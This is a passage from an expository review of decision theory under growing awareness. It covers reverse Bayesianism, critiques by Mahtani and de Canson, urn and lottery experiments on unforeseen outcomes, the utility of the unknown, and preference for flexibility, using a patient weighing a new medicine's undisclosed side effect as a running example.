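A defender could reply that you should have drawn this conclusion already, since you knew about the owner. Steele and Stefánsson answer that you lacked a step in the argument until you thought of language difficulty. Another reply is that the new idea leaves the ratios unchanged, and an ordinary piece of learning then changes them. Steele and Stefánsson object that nothing happens to prompt this learning. That seems right when the thought just occurs to someone in front of a cinema. It is less convincing when another person raises the possibility, because an adviser's decision to mention a side effect is itself evidence. As in Halpern and Piermont's model, the patient might then have less faith in what doctors know about the medicine, and lower the ratio of success to failure.

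Steele and Stefánsson therefore keep the ratio rule only where the new possibility is evidentially irrelevant to the two old ones. Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, quotes a precise version of this condition from their earlier work. Let *N* mean that at least one of the new propositions is true. The discovery is irrelevant to *A* and *B* if both are incompatible with *N*, or if

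*p*′(*A* given *N*) / *p*′(*B* given *N*) = *p*(*A*) / *p*(*B*)

This condition has two problems. In the film example, the new propositions are "easy" and "difficult", and one of them must be true, so *N* is certain. The condition then holds exactly when the ratio of thriller to comedy has not changed, so the restricted rule adds nothing. In the patient example, success and failure both exclude the third effect, so the discovery automatically counts as irrelevant and the ratio has to stay at four to one. But the suspicious patient was reacting to the news that the third effect could happen, not to its happening, and the condition does not test whether such news is relevant.

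### Two discoveries with the same form

Mahtani has a more general objection, based on two examples that look formally alike. In the first, you are staying in a flat that Bob rents from a landlord who also lives there. You hear someone singing in the shower and give probability 0.5 to it being Bob and 0.5 to it being the landlord. Then it occurs to you that there may be another tenant. It seems natural to shift some probability from both Bob and the landlord to this other tenant, which might leave Bob and the landlord with 0.4 each and give the other tenant 0.2. Bob and the landlord are still equally likely, but the probability that the singer is a tenant has risen from 0.5 to 0.6.

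In the second example, someone is about to toss a fair ten-pence coin. You believe that the tails side always shows a lion, so you give 0.5 to heads and 0.5 to the lion. You then discover that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead. Heads should stay at 0.5, because a new design on the tails side is no reason to think that heads is less likely. Only the lion should lose probability. If you treated this discovery like the other tenant, you would wrongly lower heads too, giving 0.4 to heads, 0.4 to the lion and 0.2 to Stonehenge.

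The two people start with matching probabilities and discover possibilities that are logically related to the old ones in the same way, yet they should respond differently. Mahtani concludes that no formal restriction on reverse Bayesianism can give the right answer in both cases. The coin is also a problem in the narrow setting that Steele and Stefánsson were prepared to concede. If the known consequences of the toss are "heads" and "lion", Stonehenge is a new consequence that excludes both, and awareness consistency requires you to remain indifferent between betting on heads and on the lion. A defender can avoid this by describing the old consequence as "tails", so that the discovery only splits it, but then the right answer depends on how the modeller describes the person's old beliefs.

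The patient faces the same ambiguity. They might treat the third effect like the other tenant, as a rival to both success and failure. They might also treat it like Stonehenge, as one more way of not being cured, and leave success at 0.8. The table compares these responses with that of the suspicious patient, using illustrative numbers for the latter and assuming that the old medicine stays at 0.6:

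| How the patient takes the news | Success | Failure | Third effect | New medicine is better if *u* is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rival to both old outcomes | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.20 | −20 |
| One way of not being cured | 0.80 | 0 | 0.20 | −100 |
| A sign that the medicine is less effective | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |

An adviser that knew the patient's old probabilities, and knew that the patient accepted the figure of 0.2, would still not know which row to expect.

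Mahtani thinks the missing information lies in unconscious attitudes that people already have. If you were visiting a shared house for the first time and learned for certain that it had another tenant, you would be mildly interested. If you learned the same about a small flat where you had often stayed with close friends, you would be astonished. You had not thought of the other tenant in either case, so something else about your state of mind must explain the difference. If people have such attitudes, an adviser could look for them in how someone reacts to related news or where they bother to check. This would help when someone has overlooked a possibility, but Mahtani sets aside radically new concepts, and the concept the patient lacks for the third effect may be one of these.

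### Was there room for it all along?

All these difficulties arise because the old list of possibilities was treated as complete. De Canson (2024) argues in *The Nature of Awareness Growth* that it never should have been. Someone who has received a wrapped book and can think only of novels and poetry should list three possibilities: a novel, poetry, and something else. When they learn about short stories, they split "something else" into short stories and whatever remains. De Canson calls this the refinement view, because it leaves no cases of expansion. On this view, orthodox Bayesian theory can handle awareness growth without any special additions.

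The "something else" entry is a catch-all proposition, and many philosophers consider it defective because they think nobody could sensibly assign a probability to a possibility they cannot describe. De Canson replies that people often can. If the book comes from a friend who loves experimental literature, it may well be neither a novel nor poetry. A physicist who knows how many past theories have failed may be confident that nobody has yet formulated the true theory. Some familiar possibilities are just as hard to assess, such as two scientific theories when the evidence does not decide between them.

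Steele and Stefánsson raise a different objection to catch-alls. They argue that to make sense of "everything else", a person would have to grasp a complete set of possibilities and subtract the ones they can name. They prefer to define the list of possibilities by what the person is aware of, and to leave open whether rationality requires a catch-all.

De Canson, in *On Algebra Relativisation*, answers that their approach has an absurd consequence. Someone who can name only thrillers and comedies would have to be certain that the film is one or the other, and so should be willing to bet their life on it. But failing to think of another genre is different from believing that there is none. Similarly, in the patient's case, the original table gives success and failure a combined probability of one, but few real patients would bet their lives that a new medicine can have no other outcome.

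Suppose, then, that the patient's real probabilities were 0.60 for success, 0.15 for failure and 0.25 for something else. Hearing of the third effect might split the 0.25 into 0.20 for that effect and 0.05 for whatever remains. Success and failure would keep their exact probabilities, not just their ratio. If this account is right and the disclosure brings no other evidence, an adviser that knew the 0.25 could predict that the patient would give the third effect a probability of at most 0.25. It could not predict the split, or how the patient would connect the third effect with the old medicine. If the adviser also reports that 20 people in 100 suffer the effect, that is evidence, and ordinary Bayesian updating on it may raise the combined probability of the third effect and the remainder above 0.25.

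De Canson's argument is convincing for people who suspect they are missing something, but it is less clear that it describes someone to whom this has never occurred. De Canson would still include the catch-all for that person, unless they positively believe that nothing else is possible, on the grounds that the list should reflect what a person takes to be possible rather than what they are thinking about. That is reasonable for judging what the patient ought to believe. But to predict the patient's behaviour, the adviser needs a number for the catch-all, and a patient who has never considered the question may not have one.

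### Evidence that comes with the idea

Disclosures usually combine a new concept with some facts about it. *Unforeseen Evidence* (Piermont, 2021) proposes a rule for updating on both, called extended Bayesianism. The person behaves as if they first spread their old probabilities over the finer possibilities, without changing the total for any old possibility, and then conditionalised on what they had learned. The first step may be purely hypothetical.

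In Piermont's example, a patient waiting for test results assigns probability 1/2 to disease A, 1/4 to B and 1/4 to C. The doctor calls to say that C has two variants and that the tests rule out the second. If the patient divides C's probability equally between its variants, each gets 1/8. Removing the second variant and rescaling gives 4/7 for A, 2/7 for B and 1/7 for the first variant of C. A is still twice as likely as B, because the tests rule out no part of either, while the probability of C has fallen from 1/4 to 1/7.

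The patient had no earlier view about the variants, so the equal division is only one possibility. A's probability would have risen almost to 2/3 if nearly all of C's probability had gone to the excluded variant, and stayed close to 1/2 if nearly none had. An adviser that accepted extended Bayesianism could therefore predict the exact ratio of A to B and a range for A.

If the news divides every old possibility, extended Bayesianism requires only that anything that had probability zero still has it. Suppose the adviser tells the patient that their illness has two genetic types, and that they have the first. Each of the four original states could occur with either type, and the patient has no earlier beliefs about which type goes with which state. The patient's probabilities for those states could then move almost anywhere. Piermont compares such news to a paradigm shift and regards the lack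 of constraint as a virtue of the theory, because the old beliefs have no bearing on the new evidence. If so, an adviser may be least able to predict the effects of the disclosures that matter most.

Reverse Bayesianism is the special case in which the person becomes aware of something but learns nothing else. *Reverse Bayesianism: A Generalization* (Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø, 2020) also relaxes the original theory so that discovering a new consequence can rule out some old states. Then only the probability ratios among the remaining states have to stay the same.

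### From beliefs to choices

An adviser may never see the patient's probabilities and may have to rely on the patient's choices. Chambers and Hayashi (2018), in *Reverse Bayesianism: A Comment*, show that such choices reveal very little. When someone discovers a new consequence, Karni and Vierø's model allows any reversal of preference among the available actions, even if an observer knows exactly how the person ranks the consequences.

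Suppose the adviser knows that patients rank success above failure and failure above the third effect. A patient who used to prefer the new medicine may switch to the old one because they now think the new one often causes the third effect. Another patient may switch the other way because they associate the effect with the old medicine. Both can keep all their old ratios. Imaginary bets on the states would show whether they had done so, but real patients can choose only between the two medicines.

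Schipper (2025), in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*, responds that this criticism is aimed at how Karni and Vierø construct states, not at the ratio rule itself. In their construction, a new consequence might follow from any act. An adviser that has told the patient which medicine causes the third effect, and how often, has already ruled out many of these possibilities. It still needs *u* to predict the patient's choice, and the ratio rule gives no information about *u*.

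Schipper also shows that someone can appear to break the rule while following it within each set of probabilities they consider. Suppose a person is 90 per cent confident in a set that makes two events equally likely, and 10 per cent confident in another that makes the first event twice as likely as the second. They act on whichever set they trust most. After a discovery, a set can be extended in more than one way, because the rule does not fix the new probabilities. If the first set has ten equally plausible extensions, each gets 9 per cent of the person's confidence. If the second has only one, it gets the full 10 per cent and becomes the set they trust most. The ratio they act on changes from one-to-one to two-to-one, although they have kept every ratio within each original set and the same total confidence in each.

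The result depends on the person acting on a single favourite set, because someone who averaged over all the sets would keep the old ratio. But it is not unusual for people to hold one working theory and switch when another looks better. So if a patient's ratios change after a disclosure, an adviser cannot assume that the patient reasoned badly, or even that the patient took the disclosure as evidence about the old outcomes.

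## How do people react to the unforeseen in experiments?

To predict how a patient will respond to a disclosure, an adviser needs to know how people actually behave, whether or not it is rational. Economists have tested two parts of reverse Bayesianism in the laboratory: that the ratios between old probabilities stay the same, and that people remain equally willing to take risks over familiar outcomes. *Revising Beliefs in Light of Unforeseen Events* (Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues, 2025) is the main work on the ratios.

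### A new prize in an old urn

Becker and colleagues ran their first experiment, described in a 2021 working paper, with 344 people in Heidelberg and Karlsruhe. The participants watched an assistant draw a ball from an urn 20 times, putting it back each time. The urn held 24 balls marked 80 and 36 marked 190, but the participants did not know how many there were of each kind. The numbers on the balls were prizes in tokens worth five euro cents each. Participants estimated the probability of each prize and named the lowest price at which they would sell a draw from the urn. The payment rules made honest answers the most profitable.

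The experimenters then brought out a second urn of 15 identical balls, worth 15 tokens each in some sessions and 375 in others. They showed everyone one ball and emptied the rest into the first urn. The participants, who did not know how many balls had gone in, estimated the probabilities of all three prizes and named a new price. All the original balls were still in the urn, so the ratio of 80s to 190s was still 24 to 36. Their true probabilities fell from 0.40 and 0.60 to 0.32 and 0.48, leaving 0.20 for the new prize.

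Ideally, the surprise would have come without warning and also affected what people earned, but Becker and colleagues worried that combining the two would amount to deception. They therefore used two conditions. Without a warning, participants heard that the original urn held "two and only two prizes", and their first price applied to a draw from that urn. With a warning, they heard that the experimenters might add new kinds of balls at any point, and their first price applied to a draw from the combined urn. Each condition had a low-prize and a high-prize version, which makes four groups:

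| | No warning, low prize | No warning, high prize | Warning, low prize | Warning, high prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 76 | 75 | 93 | 100 |
| Kept exactly the same ratio | 23 | 12 | 23 | 10 |
| Left some probability for other prizes, before the surprise | 1 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Left some probability for other prizes, after it | 10 | 7 | 16 | 11 |
| Average asking price before, in tokens | 110 | 110 | 138 | 135 |
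| Average asking price after, in tokens | 86 | 154 | 97 | 178 |

Becker and colleagues tested the rule by dividing each person's probability for the 80 prize by their probability for the 190 prize, before and after the surprise. In three groups the ratio did not move systematically in either direction. In the group that was warned and saw the high prize, the ratio moved one way for 61 people and the other way for 29, a split that is unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.004 after correction for multiple tests). But the average change was tiny, and a Bayesian version of the test favoured "no change" by more than six to one in every group. On average, participants lowered their probabilities for the old prizes by about 8 to 14 percentage points, so they had not simply ignored the new balls.

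This is good evidence that the rule describes the average response, but it is weaker evidence about individuals. Only 68 of the 343 people with usable ratios kept theirs exactly the same. Becker and colleagues cite narrow confidence intervals as a sign that 95 per cent of participants deviated very little, but those intervals describe the uncertainty about the average, not the spread between people. (Their histograms are better evidence, and do show most changes close to zero.)

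Small deviations can matter when a choice is close. Suppose the patient gives the third effect a probability of 0.2. If the ratio of success to failure stays at 4, the patient should prefer the new medicine when *u*, the utility of the third effect, is above −20. The threshold is about −11 if the ratio falls to 3.5, and about −27 if it rises to 4.5.

### Do people expect the unexpected?

The participants' estimates did not have to add up to 100 per cent, so anyone who suspected that there were other prizes could leave some probability unassigned. Before the surprise, only 10 of the 344 participants did so, and only 6 of the 193 who had heard that new prizes might be coming. After the surprise, 27 of those 193 did, but the increase was statistically significant only for the low prize.

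The second experiment had very different results. At the University of Warwick, 174 people made 30 draws from each of four virtual urns, each containing 100 marbles in two, three or four colours. They did not know which colours to expect, or how many. After every draw, they estimated how many marbles in the urn were of each colour they had seen, and how many were of colours they had not yet seen. The estimate for unseen colours started high and fell with more draws, but about a third of participants still expected an unseen colour after the thirtieth draw.

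That is not unreasonable. A colour with 12 marbles in 100 has only about a 2 per cent chance of staying hidden for 30 draws, but a colour with a single marble has a 74 per cent chance. It is more surprising that so few people in the first experiment left any room for other prizes after 20 draws. The experiments differed in several ways, but one obvious difference is that only the second asked people directly about outcomes they had not seen. Perhaps many people have no active belief in "something else" until a question prompts them to form one. This would be a problem for an adviser who wanted to use de Canson's catch-all to predict a patient's reaction, because the patient might not have a number in mind until the adviser asked for it.

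Discoveries also changed how many more discoveries people expected. In the marble experiment, each new colour lowered people's estimate of the number of marbles in unseen colours by about 8, while each further draw lowered it by less than one. People who saw four colours in the first urn did not expect more colours in later urns than people who saw two. In the first experiment, however, the surprise made some people more open to further surprises. Karni and Vierø's theory allows both responses, so neither result contradicts it.

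The ratios mostly held for the marbles too. Becker and colleagues compared the estimates for known colours immediately before and after a new one appeared. They found no significant shift in any of their nine tests after correction, although two were significant before it. However, about two thirds of the people who kept a ratio constant had left both numbers unchanged, perhaps because a button let them re-enter their previous answers. It is hard to tell whether they were following the rule or just saving effort.

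Becker and colleagues are more impressed by the result because the same people seemed to break ordinary Bayesian rules. When a new colour appeared, the sum of participants' estimates for that colour and the colours still unseen averaged between 1.2 and 2.3 times their previous estimate for all unseen colours. Becker and colleagues treat any increase as an error known as unpacking, in which people give more probability to a possibility once someone divides it into parts. That standard is too strict here, because the draw is evidence. Someone who thinks that roughly 10 marbles have unseen colours, and then draws one of them, has good reason to raise that estimate. The participants may have raised their estimates too far, but a test of whether the total went up cannot show whether they did.

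### When the old urn may be gone

Becker (2023) acknowledges a weakness in both experiments in *Elicitation of beliefs in light of decision environment changes*. If a new event carries no information about the old ones, someone who carefully follows the ratio rule will give the same answers as someone who never thinks about the ratio. The same document registers a third experiment designed to tell them apart.

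In one experiment, 241 people made 40 draws from each of three virtual urns, knowing that the mix of colours might change partway through. The change could happen after the thirtieth draw from the first urn, the twentieth from the second and the tenth from the third. About half the participants also knew that any new mix would have five equally common colours. Suppose a participant has concluded that red marbles are three times as common as blue ones, and then draws a green marble after a change has become possible. The green marble suggests that the mix has changed. If the new mix has five equally common colours, red and blue are now equally likely, so a thoughtful participant should move the estimated ratio of red to blue closer to one to one.

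*Revising beliefs in light of unforeseen events*, published in the *Journal of the European Economic Association* (2025), concludes that people preserve the ratios between the probabilities of known events when the new world contains elements of the old one, but "eventually overhaul their model of the old world" when a regime change is possible. The 2021 working paper has only the first two experiments, as do the slides that Becker and colleagues presented in August 2023, which announce plans to study a "paradigm shift". The published contrast therefore appears to combine the findings of those two experiments with those of a third.

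This fits Steele and Stefánsson's view that a discovery should change the old ratios when it is evidence about the old possibilities. It also means that an adviser needs to know how the patient interprets the news before applying the ratio rule. A patient who takes the third effect to be one more side effect of a well-understood drug is like someone watching new balls go into a familiar urn. A patient who concludes that the drug does not work the way doctors had thought may also stop trusting the old figures for success and failure. The third experiment only partly shows how that second patient would react, because its participants knew in advance that the mix might change. The word "eventually" also suggests that people may need time to rebuild their beliefs, so a patient's first reaction to a disclosure may not last.

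### Does a surprise change how people take risks?

Even if an adviser could predict the patient's new probabilities, it would also need to know whether the old utilities still applied. Karni and Vierø's theory assumes that they do.

*Past experience of uncertainty affects risk aversion* (Mengel, Tsakas and Vostroknutov, 2015) reports that experience of the unknown can change how people gamble. More than 500 people made 32 choices between a lottery and a sure payment. For the first 16, one group knew everything about the lottery, another knew the outcomes but not their probabilities, and a third had imperfect knowledge of both. Everyone then faced the same 16 choices. In these, the third group chose high-variance lotteries less often than the other groups did and low-variance lotteries more often, which suggests that they had become more averse to risk.

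Ma and Schipper (2017), in *Does Exposure to Unawareness Affect Risk Preferences?*, took inspiration from this study but did not find the effect. Their 437 participants, at the University of California, Davis, made 16 choices between sure payments and a lottery with an average value of $13.39, then faced a different lottery, and then repeated the 16 choices. This second lottery had outcomes of $0, $8, $14, $20 and $25, but one group saw only the last three and had no indication that there were others. When a hidden outcome came up, participants saw a red notice beginning "Surprise!"

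Ma and Schipper hid some of a lottery's outcomes from participants. Stating the probabilities of the visible outcomes would have revealed this, because they would have added up to less than one. Ma and Schipper instead described how likely the visible outcomes were relative to one another, for example that $14 was 12 times as likely as $25. Based on the three visible outcomes, the lottery was worth an average of $17.32, more than any of the sure payments on offer. Its real average was only $13.00, and nearly a third of draws produced one of the hidden outcomes.

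Even so, it had no significant effect on how people valued the original lottery. Compared with a control group that saw everything, the estimated difference was 4 cents, with a margin of error of about 50 cents either way. Neither the groups that knew some outcomes were missing nor a group that knew all the outcomes but not all the likelihoods differed significantly from the control group. The measurements were noisy, as nearly 40 per cent of participants switched back and forth between the lottery and the sure payments in ways that expected utility cannot explain. Excluding them did not change the conclusion.

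The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest, partly because it is debatable what Mengel and colleagues measured. People with "imperfect knowledge" of the outcomes may be unaware that anything is missing, or they may know that the list is incomplete and be very uncertain about the rest. Ma and Schipper put these conditions into separate groups, while Mengel and colleagues had a single treatment for unawareness. It is also unclear whether the later caution reflects a change in preferences. Participants who have already been surprised may suspect that the next lottery has hidden outcomes too. They would then avoid risky lotteries even if they valued each amount of money as before, and a method that estimates risk attitudes from the stated probabilities would record this suspicion as risk aversion.

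Ma and Schipper's design usefully measures the same people before and after the surprise, but it uses only one lottery, and Mengel and colleagues found effects that depended on a lottery's variance. Ma and Schipper call their result preliminary and warn that failing to find a change does not show that preferences are stable. The adviser can still reasonably assume that risk preferences are stable for small gambles for money, but this has not been established.

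A warning alone may also affect what people will pay or accept. In Becker and colleagues' first experiment, people who had heard that new prizes might appear asked about 25 tokens more for a draw, even before any did. Becker and colleagues interpret this as hope outweighing fear, an attitude that *Awareness of Unawareness* (Karni and Vierø, 2014) represents as the utility of the unknown. But they point out that asking for a selling price tends to make people think about what they might be giving up. The worst possible prize was also a gain, so there was little to fear. A patient who hears that a medicine may have unknown effects could easily feel more fear than hope.

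### From urns to missing concepts

All of these participants already had the concepts they needed. They had not expected a prize of 375 tokens, but they immediately understood it and knew it was better than 190. Becker and colleagues accept that their surprises were easy to understand. In a 2022 version of the working paper, they also count an event as unforeseen even if a person has considered it and given it probability zero, so the experiments cannot separate unawareness from firm disbelief. They are better evidence about the patient who has overlooked a side effect than about one who has no concept of it.

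The first experiment also made the ratio rule unusually easy to justify, because participants could see that the old balls were still in the urn and that new ones had been added. The new medicine's third effect, by contrast, was a possible result all along. Some of the cases that the patient had counted as successes or failures may really have been cases of the third effect, and the urn experiments don't indicate which. In Mahtani's terms, the new prize is like the other tenant, who takes some probability from both of the old suspects. No version of the experiment resembled the coin with Stonehenge on it.

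Money also makes preferences much easier to predict. Average asking prices fell when the new prize was low and rose when it was high. This was predictable without asking the participants, since people almost always prefer more money to less. An adviser cannot predict the patient's reaction to the third effect this way, because no such general rule gives the value of *u*.

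## Can people have preferences about outcomes they cannot describe?

The patient cannot have a view about the third effect in particular before learning what it is. But a patient who suspects that the new medicine might have an effect nobody has mentioned may fear it or be curious about it, and either feeling can determine which medicine they take. Economists have tried to infer such attitudes from people's choices, either by giving an unknown outcome a value of its own or by looking at what people will give up to keep their options open.

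### Putting a value on "none of the above"

In *Awareness of Unawareness*, Karni and Vierø add a catch-all consequence, *x*, to the person's list of consequences. It means "none of the outcomes I can describe", and the person does not know whether it stands for one undiscovered outcome, many or none. Karni and Vierø's example is a choice between an established medicine and a newly approved one. With *x* included, each medicine can have any of three consequences, so there are nine states.

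Suppose a cautious patient thinks that the old medicine succeeds with probability 0.5. It has been in use for years, so the patient is sure that it has no unknown effects. For the new medicine, the patient's probabilities are 0.56 for success, 0.24 for failure and 0.20 for something unknown. The table treats the two medicines' results as independent, which keeps the numbers simple and does not affect the comparison:

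| | New medicine succeeds | New medicine fails | New medicine has an unknown effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old medicine succeeds | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Old medicine fails | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Old medicine has an unknown effect | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The adviser's table would include the name of the third effect, for which the patient has only a placeholder. The patient can fully describe the four states in which each medicine either succeeds or fails, but the other five contain at least one unknown each.

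Economists infer a person's utilities from the bets that person would accept, and it must be possible to settle those bets once the outcome is known. A bet that pays *x* cannot always be settled. If each medicine turns out either to succeed or to fail, there is no new outcome to give the patient. If the new medicine does have an unknown effect, the patient can receive that effect, whatever it is. Karni and Vierø therefore allow bets that pay success or failure in any state, but *x* only in the five states that contain an unknown. Taking either medicine counts as such a bet, but "*x* for certain" does not. For the same reason, they do not simply add *x* to a standard model, which would require people to compare *x* for certain with everything else.

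The restriction leaves open whether a person's value for *x* might vary with what the bet pays in the four describable states. Karni and Vierø exclude this with an axiom called separability. If two bets differ only in the states with an unknown, the person's ranking of them must not depend on what both pay elsewhere. Together with versions of the usual axioms of expected utility, this implies that the person values an act *f* at

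Σ *p*(*s*)*u*(*f*(*s*)) over the fully describable states + Σ *p*(*s*)*u*\*(*f*(*s*)) over the others

The function *u*\* agrees with *u* about success and failure, and adds a single new number, *u*\*(*x*), which is the utility of the unknown.

Let success be worth 1 and failure 0, which is the earlier scale divided by 100. The old medicine is then worth 0.5 and the new one 0.56 + 0.2*u*\*(*x*). The new one is better only if *u*\*(*x*) is above −0.3, so a patient can rationally turn it down even though it is more likely to succeed.

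We can find *u*\*(*x*) by offering the patient a hypothetical choice that applies only if an unknown effect turns up. The patient can choose an ordinary failure or a gamble between success and the unknown effect. If the patient is indifferent when the gamble gives a one-in-three chance of success, *u*\*(*x*) must be −0.5, because 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × (−0.5) = 0. The new medicine is then worth 0.46, and the patient should take the old one. If the patient is indifferent at a one-in-five chance, *u*\*(*x*) is −0.25, and the new medicine is worth 0.51.

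In this model, a good enough chance of success can outweigh fear of the unknown. Karni and Vierø contrast this with a model by Simon Grant and John Quiggin (2015), in which an unfavourable surprise is worse than any known outcome, and any act that could lead to one ranks below every act that could not. A patient with those preferences would refuse the new medicine however likely it was to work.

Karni and Vierø also describe choices that would show that someone is considering unknown outcomes. The patient is offered a choice between a prize if the old medicine succeeds and the same prize if the new one does. A patient with *u*\*(*x*) = −0.5 will bet on the new medicine, because 0.56 is more than 0.5, but will take the old one. These choices make no sense for someone who thinks that success and failure are the only outcomes, because for them taking a medicine amounts to betting on its success.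 The test works only if the observer knows every outcome the patient has thought of, since a patient worried that the new medicine would cause nausea might choose the same way.

### Fear is not a forecast

Karni and Vierø interpret *u*\*(*x*) as the emotion that the unknown evokes, such as fear or excitement, not as a prediction of how much the patient will like the effect that actually occurs. Suppose *u*\*(*x*) is −0.1. The new medicine is then worth 0.54, and the patient takes it. If the unknown effect turns out to be the third effect, the patient may value it at −0.5 or at 0.4 once they understand it. Neither value would show that −0.1 was a mistake, because the patient was not estimating the value of the third effect.

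In *An intertemporal model of growing awareness* (Vierø, 2021), people make decisions over many periods without knowing what utility they will get from consequences they have not discovered, so they plan with an estimate of their own future utility function. When they discover something, they may abandon the plan while still believing it was right given what they were aware of when they made it. Vierø applies the model to investors who know that assets may pay off in ways nobody has imagined. Asset prices are more volatile than they would be without growing awareness, because each discovery changes what investors want to do next as well as what they expect.

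A single number for everything unknown is also very coarse. A patient might dread the unknown effects of brain surgery and hardly worry about those of a new skin cream, but the model gives both the same utility and lets only their probabilities differ. (Vierø has since worked on a version with potentially different unknowns.)

Karni and Vierø also apply the catch-all to oversights. Someone planning a journey or choosing a treatment may worry that they have overlooked an outcome they already know about. The catch-all then stands for "relevant outcomes I have forgotten", and its utility measures how much that possibility worries them. This makes the theory more widely useful, but the same negative utility could then come from a patient who fears outcomes they cannot conceive of or from one who knows they are forgetful.

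### How likely is something new?

The patient's decision depends on the 0.20 probability of the unknown as much as on *u*\*(*x*). Karni and Vierø measure this probability with a bet that pays if nothing unforeseen happens. A patient who finds the bet exactly as good as a lottery ticket with an 80 per cent chance of the same prize gives the unknown a probability of 0.20. But this only measures a belief the patient already has, and does not explain how anyone could reasonably arrive at it.

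Schipper (2022), in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, suggests an answer based on the old statistical problem of estimating how likely it is that the next animal a naturalist catches will belong to a new species. The naturalist cannot name undiscovered species, but can number them in order of appearance and reason about when a new one will turn up.

Schipper assumes that each observation comes about in a similar way, so that the order of observations does not matter. For example, three observations might contain one object twice and another once. The repeated object could appear in the first and second places, the first and third, or the second and third, and these patterns should all be equally likely. Suppose also that the probability of novelty depends only on how many observations there have been and how many kinds they contained, and that the probability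 of a known kind depends only on its own count and the total. If *T* is the number of observations, *k* the number of kinds so far and *n* the count for one particular kind, then two parameters, α and θ, fix all the probabilities:

- Probability that the next observation is something new: (α*k* + θ) / (*T* + θ)
- Probability that it is a given known kind: (*n* − α) / (*T* + θ)

Here α is at least 0 and less than 1, and θ is greater than −α. Schipper compares this to drawing balls from a mental urn. The urn starts with one black ball of weight θ, which represents novelty. When the person draws a coloured ball, they return it with another of the same colour. When they draw the black ball, they return it with an extra black ball of weight α and a ball in a new colour of weight 1 − α.

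Suppose the patient has heard about 20 people who took the new medicine, of whom 14 recovered and 6 did not. If α is 0 and θ is 5, the probability of something new is 5/25 = 0.20, with 14/25 = 0.56 for success and 6/25 = 0.24 for failure. These are the cautious patient's probabilities. A rule the mathematician Augustus De Morgan proposed in 1838 sets θ to 1 instead, which gives something new a probability of 1/21, or about 0.05. The new medicine is then better unless *u*\*(*x*) is below −3.5. Two patients with the same evidence and the same fear of the unknown could therefore make opposite choices because they use different values of θ.

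As in the experiments of Becker and colleagues, a discovery can lead people to expect fewer further discoveries or more. Karni and Vierø point out that explorers had less left to find each time they mapped a new region of the Earth, whereas the discovery of atoms or of the structure of DNA suggested that people knew less than they had thought. The parameter α allows for both. If the twenty-first person suffers the third effect, a patient with α = 0 and θ = 5 lowers the probability of a further novelty from 0.20 to 5/26, or about 0.19. A patient with α = 0.5 and θ = 3.75 also starts at 0.20, but raises it to about 0.21. (In both cases the formula keeps the ratio between the probabilities of success and failure, as reverse Bayesianism requires.)

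The formula never gives novelty a probability of zero, but nearly everyone in the first urn experiment of Becker and colleagues gave it zero after 20 draws. The formula is therefore better as advice than as a description of what people do. Using it requires a series of similar cases, which a patient considering the first drug of its kind may not have. It also doesn't predict whether the novelty will be welcome.

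### Keeping options open

A person who expects to learn something important may want to postpone a choice. *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (Kreps, 1979) builds a theory on this idea. Suppose a patient decides today whether one or both of two medicines will be available next month, and will choose which to take then. A patient who is sure of their future preferences gains nothing from having both available, because they already know which one they will take. A patient who would pay to have both must think their preferences could change.

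Kreps gave conditions under which a person values a menu *M*, meaning a set of options to choose from later, as if by the formula

*V*(*M*) = Σ *p*ₜ × max *u*ₜ(*a*), taking the best option *a* in *M* for each *t*

Each *t* is a possible future taste, *p*ₜ is its probability and *u*ₜ is the utility function that goes with it. The person imagines having each taste in turn, picks the best option on the menu for it, and averages the results. For example, the patient might come to feel relaxed about the new medicine or wary of it:

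| Future taste | Probability | Old medicine | New medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed about the new medicine | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Wary of it | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

A menu with only the old medicine is worth 0.5, and one with only the new medicine is worth 0.45. A menu with both is worth 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65, because the patient would take the new medicine if relaxed and the old one if wary. The patient should therefore be willing to give up as much as 0.15 to keep both options.

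The patient does not have to say what would make them relaxed or wary. In *Static Choice in the Presence of Unforeseen Contingencies* (1992), Kreps suggested that the future tastes could represent circumstances that the person cannot foresee. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini strengthened the theory in 2001 by considering menus of lotteries. Choices among these determine the set of future tastes essentially uniquely, so an observer can work it out from behaviour without having to guess what the person might discover. (The choices do not reveal the probabilities separately, because doubling a taste's probability has the same effect as doubling its utilities.)

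However, a preference for flexibility is only weak evidence of awareness of unawareness. A patient who expects an ordinary test result next week will also want to keep both medicines available, and the formula treats both patients as if they had listed every taste they might have. An observer would have to rule out foreseeable news before concluding that the patient is allowing for something they cannot conceive. Schipper points to later work by Piermont (2017) that uses menu choices to reveal awareness of unawareness, and to a three-period model by Asen Kochov. Vierø describes Kochov's model as a way to distinguish unforeseen events from ambiguous ones, which people can describe but find hard to assign probabilities to.

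The menus also contain only options the patient can describe today. Kreps's theory describes how a patient values known medicines when the reasons for choosing between them are still unknown, while *u*\*(*x*) is the value of an unknown result. A patient may strongly want flexibility but have no particular fear of the unknown, or the reverse.

### Can anyone estimate what the unknown is worth?

Since *u*\*(*x*) is an attitude, a patient can hardly be wrong about it. But someone who wants to do the most good for everyone their actions affect, however distant, needs to estimate how good or bad the unforeseen consequences will really be. Anthony DiGiovanni argued in a 2025 series of posts, *The challenge of unawareness for impartial altruist action guidance*, that people have no adequate basis for such an estimate.

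DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, sets out the argument in three premises:

- To prefer action A to action B on impartial grounds, we need a reason to expect that an idealised version of ourselves, able to add up all the consequences, would give A the higher expected value.
- If we understand the consequences too coarsely, we have no reason to expect this idealised self to rank A above B, below it or level with it.
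- Our understanding of the total consequences of any action, across all of space and time, is in fact that coarse.

It follows that nobody has an impartial reason to prefer any action to any other. People can still act on other values, such as honesty and compassion, so DiGiovanni does not conclude that nothing matters.

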